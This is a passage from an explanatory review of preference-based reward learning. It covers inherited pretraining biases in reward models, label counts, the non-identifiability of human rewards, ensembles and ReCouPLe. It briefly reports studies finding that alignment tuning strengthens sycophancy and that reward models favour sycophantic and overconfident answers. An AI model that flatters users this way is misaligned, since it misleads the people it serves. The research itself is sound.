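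A second word list, on moral values, gave weaker evidence. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so they may have little to do with values.

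To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 assign to these words. They found the same agency and communion pattern in both the chat versions and the versions with pretraining only, so the difference existed before any preference training.

They also compared the two models across their whole shared vocabulary. POLAR's starting point was that a reward function corresponds to the ratio between two policies. Christian and colleagues used this in reverse, treating Llama as if it were Gemma after training on some unknown reward, and calculated that reward for each word. With $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's, their score is

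$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

The factor $\tfrac12(p+q)$ removes noise from words that both models consider very unlikely. In a made-up example, a word with $p=0.03$ and $q=0.30$ scores 0.38, while a junk string with $p=10^{-12}$ and $q=10^{-9}$ scores almost zero, even though its log ratio is three times as large.

Of about 85,500 words and word parts, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

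### How much preference training changes

The ten reward models came from several developers, so their training could also explain the differences. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own, starting from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) and using the same settings and data for both. They used 77,000 preferences from one dataset, or 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from another.

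In the run with 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps (about 64,000 comparisons), then stayed roughly constant for the remaining 5,600 steps. Across the runs, the amount of data mattered more than its source, and the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences to fade.

The reward model built on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, had an even stronger bias toward communion than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both of the others after training on about 100,000 preferences. During the run with 77,000 preferences, its bias toward communion seemed, if anything, to grow.

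The gap was also large between a Llama and a Gemma reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method is designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the network's biases too, so the same number of labels might still close the gap under ordinary training.

Most of the methods described so far use far fewer labels than this. SSPO's main result used 611, and the robot studies often used 50 to 2,000. Christian and colleagues tested no fewer than 13,000. If the pattern holds below that, a few hundred labels on general topics would leave such a preference nearly unchanged.

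These results call for caution because most of the evidence comes from one-word answers, though the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several words. The controlled runs used small models, and the training curves follow a single question. Christian and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these reward models, so the effect on full conversations is unknown. A closing gap shows only that two reward models agree with each other, not that they agree with the people who gave the labels.

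A study of chat models found something similar by a different route. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave the models scenes such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star out of five. The model chose one of eight replies. Murthy and colleagues then fitted a psychological model of polite speech, which explains the choices by a weighted sum of three goals:

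$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The goals are to inform the listener, make them feel good, and come across as balancing the two in a particular way.

Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, with two algorithms each. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. As expected, a dataset that emphasizes harmlessness increased the weight on making people feel good. But Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama did, regardless of dataset or algorithm.

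When the algorithm used a reward model, all four combinations of model and dataset ended up projecting about the same balance between informing and pleasing. With DPO, which doesn't use a reward model, Qwen and Llama still differed. One possible reason is that all the runs with a reward model used the same one, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama. If so, some of Qwen's behavior would have come from Llama's pretraining.

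### Where the prior comes from

Designers choose some assumptions deliberately. For example, a designer who trains on cropped clips assumes that people would give the same answer for the cropped clip as for the original. That assumption can be wrong, but other people can at least read it and object.

Constitutional rules are the clearest case. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model ranks candidate answers according to written principles. One test used 200 hiring cases, each shown once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and the researchers added known amounts of bias to the resulting labels. Anyone can inspect the principles, but a pretrained model applies them, so its rankings in borderline cases still depend on what it learned in pretraining.

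Other assumptions are unintended side effects of the method. Recording a robot's position in meters can make it bend its joints instead of traveling, and self-training can reinforce early mistakes. Random starting weights can even affect the labels. Verma and Kambhampati point out that uneven starting rewards influence where the agent goes, and therefore which clips the person sees. Many of the first pairs of clips then look almost the same. A developer can detect the effect of the starting weights by repeating the run with different ones, but this won't reveal a poor choice of units.

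The pretraining data is the hardest source to inspect. Developers filter it, but no one chose Gemma's preference for love over freedom. Chance during pretraining also affects what a model learns later. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, then fine-tuned each on the same task. Only some learned a rule that carried over to new kinds of examples, and neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar examples showed which ones had. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning 14 times for seven of the models, most of the seven gave similar results each time, so the outcome depended mainly on the pretraining run.

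Some biases arise after pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers doubled the proportion of biased responses in a 7-billion-parameter model, from 17.8% to 35.8%, though the biases that best survived rewording of the question were more often inherited from pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that most pretrained models almost never showed sycophancy or similar tendencies to follow a hint in the prompt, but that later tuning strengthened the internal signal behind these tendencies three- to fivefold.

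Qwen was again the exception, because its pretrained version already followed such hints. This may be because its developers used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. If so, the preference training of those earlier models influenced Qwen's prior.

### Whether any reward can be learned without assumptions

One reply to these findings is that all learning needs assumptions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning algorithms do equally badly when averaged over every possible set of data. Learning works in practice because the world has regularities and learners assume them.

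*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more specific result for human preferences. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns what the person wants into what they do, mistakes included. Their behavior is then $\pi=p(R)$. For any behavior $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R)=\pi$, because we can always choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. More observations don't help identify $R$, because the theorem already assumes we know what the person would do in every situation.

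The usual way out of such results is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants only to perform exactly the actions they perform.
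- The person wants the opposite and reliably chooses the worst option.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation has to be longer because it must record many human biases. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confident play that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

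The same ambiguity affects preference labels. Add a factor $\beta$ for how reliably people choose to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Reversing the sign of both $\beta$ and $R$ leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of labels could confirm that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. The usual formula assumes this by setting $\beta=1$. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption.

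Learning people's biases from data doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a network to imitate how simulated agents with various biases plan their routes. They had to assume that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that it plans fairly well or that its true reward is known for some tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the bias.

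A prior can also correct people's mistakes. Wen and colleagues asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right 60% of the time. A Llama model trained on labels it had generated itself with ICM was right about 80% of the time, as often as when it was trained on the correct labels.

That question has a factual answer, and the pretrained model had better evidence about it than the people did. The invented person in the same study preferred poems about the sun, and pretraining could supply no fact to correct that preference. A single label that contradicts the prior looks the same whether it is a mistake or an unusual preference.

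Even a prior that is right on average can treat such a person badly. Suppose 20 people in 21 prefer tactful criticism and one prefers it blunt, so odds of 20 to 1 describe the group exactly. Each person gives the same number of relevant labels, 70% of which match their preference, and the program picks the more probable reward function for each of them. These are the chances that it picks correctly:

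| Relevant labels per person | With the prior, someone who prefers tact | With the prior, someone who prefers bluntness | With even odds, anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 46% | 90% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 90% | 98% |

With three labels, the prior raises average accuracy from 78% to 95%, so a benchmark would show a large reduction in the number of labels needed. But for the person who prefers bluntness, accuracy falls from 78% to zero, because even three consistent labels can't outweigh the prior.

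The theorem is therefore an argument against learning a reward from labels alone, but it doesn't justify any particular prior. Almost everyone would accept the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer, and labels can't test it. But people disagree about love and freedom, and enough labels on that question could show what a given group thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a minimal set of assumptions, which is quite different from accepting whatever assumptions a base model contains.

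### Comparing reward models from different base models

A developer can look for an inherited preference by training reward models from several base models on the same labels. Where the reward models disagree, the labels were not enough to determine the reward.

The usual way to build such a group takes less compute but reveals less. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), every member starts as a copy of one pretrained network. The copies differ in their random final layer and in which labels they train on. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten score layers on a single frozen Gemma model. The layers disagreed meaningfully, but all ten use the same 2,048 features, so none can use information missing from those features.

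*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, but when one picked an answer it had overrated, the others tended to overrate it too.

Combining different base models can also improve accuracy. In *BaseReward* (2025), making a group of reward models more varied raised its average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. But averaging the models' rewards can hide disagreements that a developer needs to see. If one model scores freedom higher and another scores love higher, the averaged reward is a compromise that no labeler chose.

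Agreement between base models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because most of them learn from much the same web pages. Gemma and Qwen both lean toward communion, so a developer who compared only those two would see less of a problem. Canavan and colleagues tried a related idea for labeling without people, combining several predictors in the hope that at least one had found the right concept. They separately tried adding correct labels from easier tasks. Each method helped sometimes, but not reliably.

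### Spending labels where the models disagree

The program can also ask people about the pairs on which the reward models disagree most. The original comparison loop selects pairs the same way, but here the reward models are built on different base models.

In the example of blunt and tactful feedback, canceling the prior took 880 labels because only one comparison in 100 was relevant. If selection made every second comparison relevant, 18 labels would be enough by calculation, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this. The survey study of 13 countries provides some related evidence, since a few well-chosen real answers made a large difference for Nigeria. That study chose its questions by a single model's uncertainty, which fails when the model is confidently wrong. Using different base models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

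Correcting a known bias may take few labels. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five strong reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The models also favored the style of particular language models and were influenced by the order of the answers. Fein and colleagues reduced the simpler biases by adjusting the reward model's internal features after training, using little labeled data and without reducing overall quality. More complex biases were harder to correct this way, and the method only works on biases that someone has already identified.

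### Asking people for their reasons

People can also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses these explanations to separate features that happened to occur together in the labeled clips. Suppose someone always picks the clip in which a robot lifts the larger of two cubes, and that cube is always red. The labels fit "larger" and "red" equally well, but the explanation "because the cube is larger" shows that the person chose by size.

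Their method, ReCouPLe, works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. It stays frozen throughout.
2. A trainable network turns each clip $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. The reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$.
3. The program splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a part at right angles to it. This splits the reward into $r_\parallel$, which the reason covers, and a remainder $r_\perp$.
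4. Training fits the person's choice using $r_\parallel$ alone, and adds the penalty $\left(r_\perp(\tau_A)-r_\perp(\tau_B)\right)^2$. Another term keeps $r_\parallel$ from taking over the whole reward.

For example, let $r_\parallel$ follow size and $r_\perp$ follow color. The chosen clip gets 2 for size and 3 for color, and the rejected clip gets 1 for size and 0 for color. The totals are 5 and 1, and color accounts for three-quarters of the gap. An ordinary reward model already predicts the choice with 98% confidence, so further training changes it little. ReCouPLe ignores color when fitting the choice, which gives only 73% confidence, and adds a penalty of 9 for the difference in color. Training therefore widens the gap in size and closes the gap in color.

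Hwang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. During training, the larger cube was always red in two of them and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colors. With camera images as input, the reward models ranked this share of the new pairs correctly:

| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
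| Choices only, all four tasks | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Choices, with reasons as an extra prediction task | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, because no single color rule fits them all. A designer who suspects a feature is misleading can therefore also vary that feature across the clips.

The gains were less consistent when the reward model received numerical states instead of images. For pulling, ReCouPLe scored 86%, below the 91% from training on choices alone. In a version with two tasks, ReCouPLe scored 82% at picking up the right cube, compared with 60% for choices alone. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the labels came with a reason. Doubling the labels from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised ReCouPLe's score to 91% but improved the other methods only slightly, so more labels helped much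 more when the model had information about which feature they concerned.

A program supplied both the choices and the reasons in these tests, and each reason was true. Real people may leave out their main reason or not know it, and writing one takes time. The frozen language model also adds its own prior. If it gives "gently" and "slowly" nearly the same vector, a person who asks for a gentle robot may get one that moves slowly but still slams the drawer.
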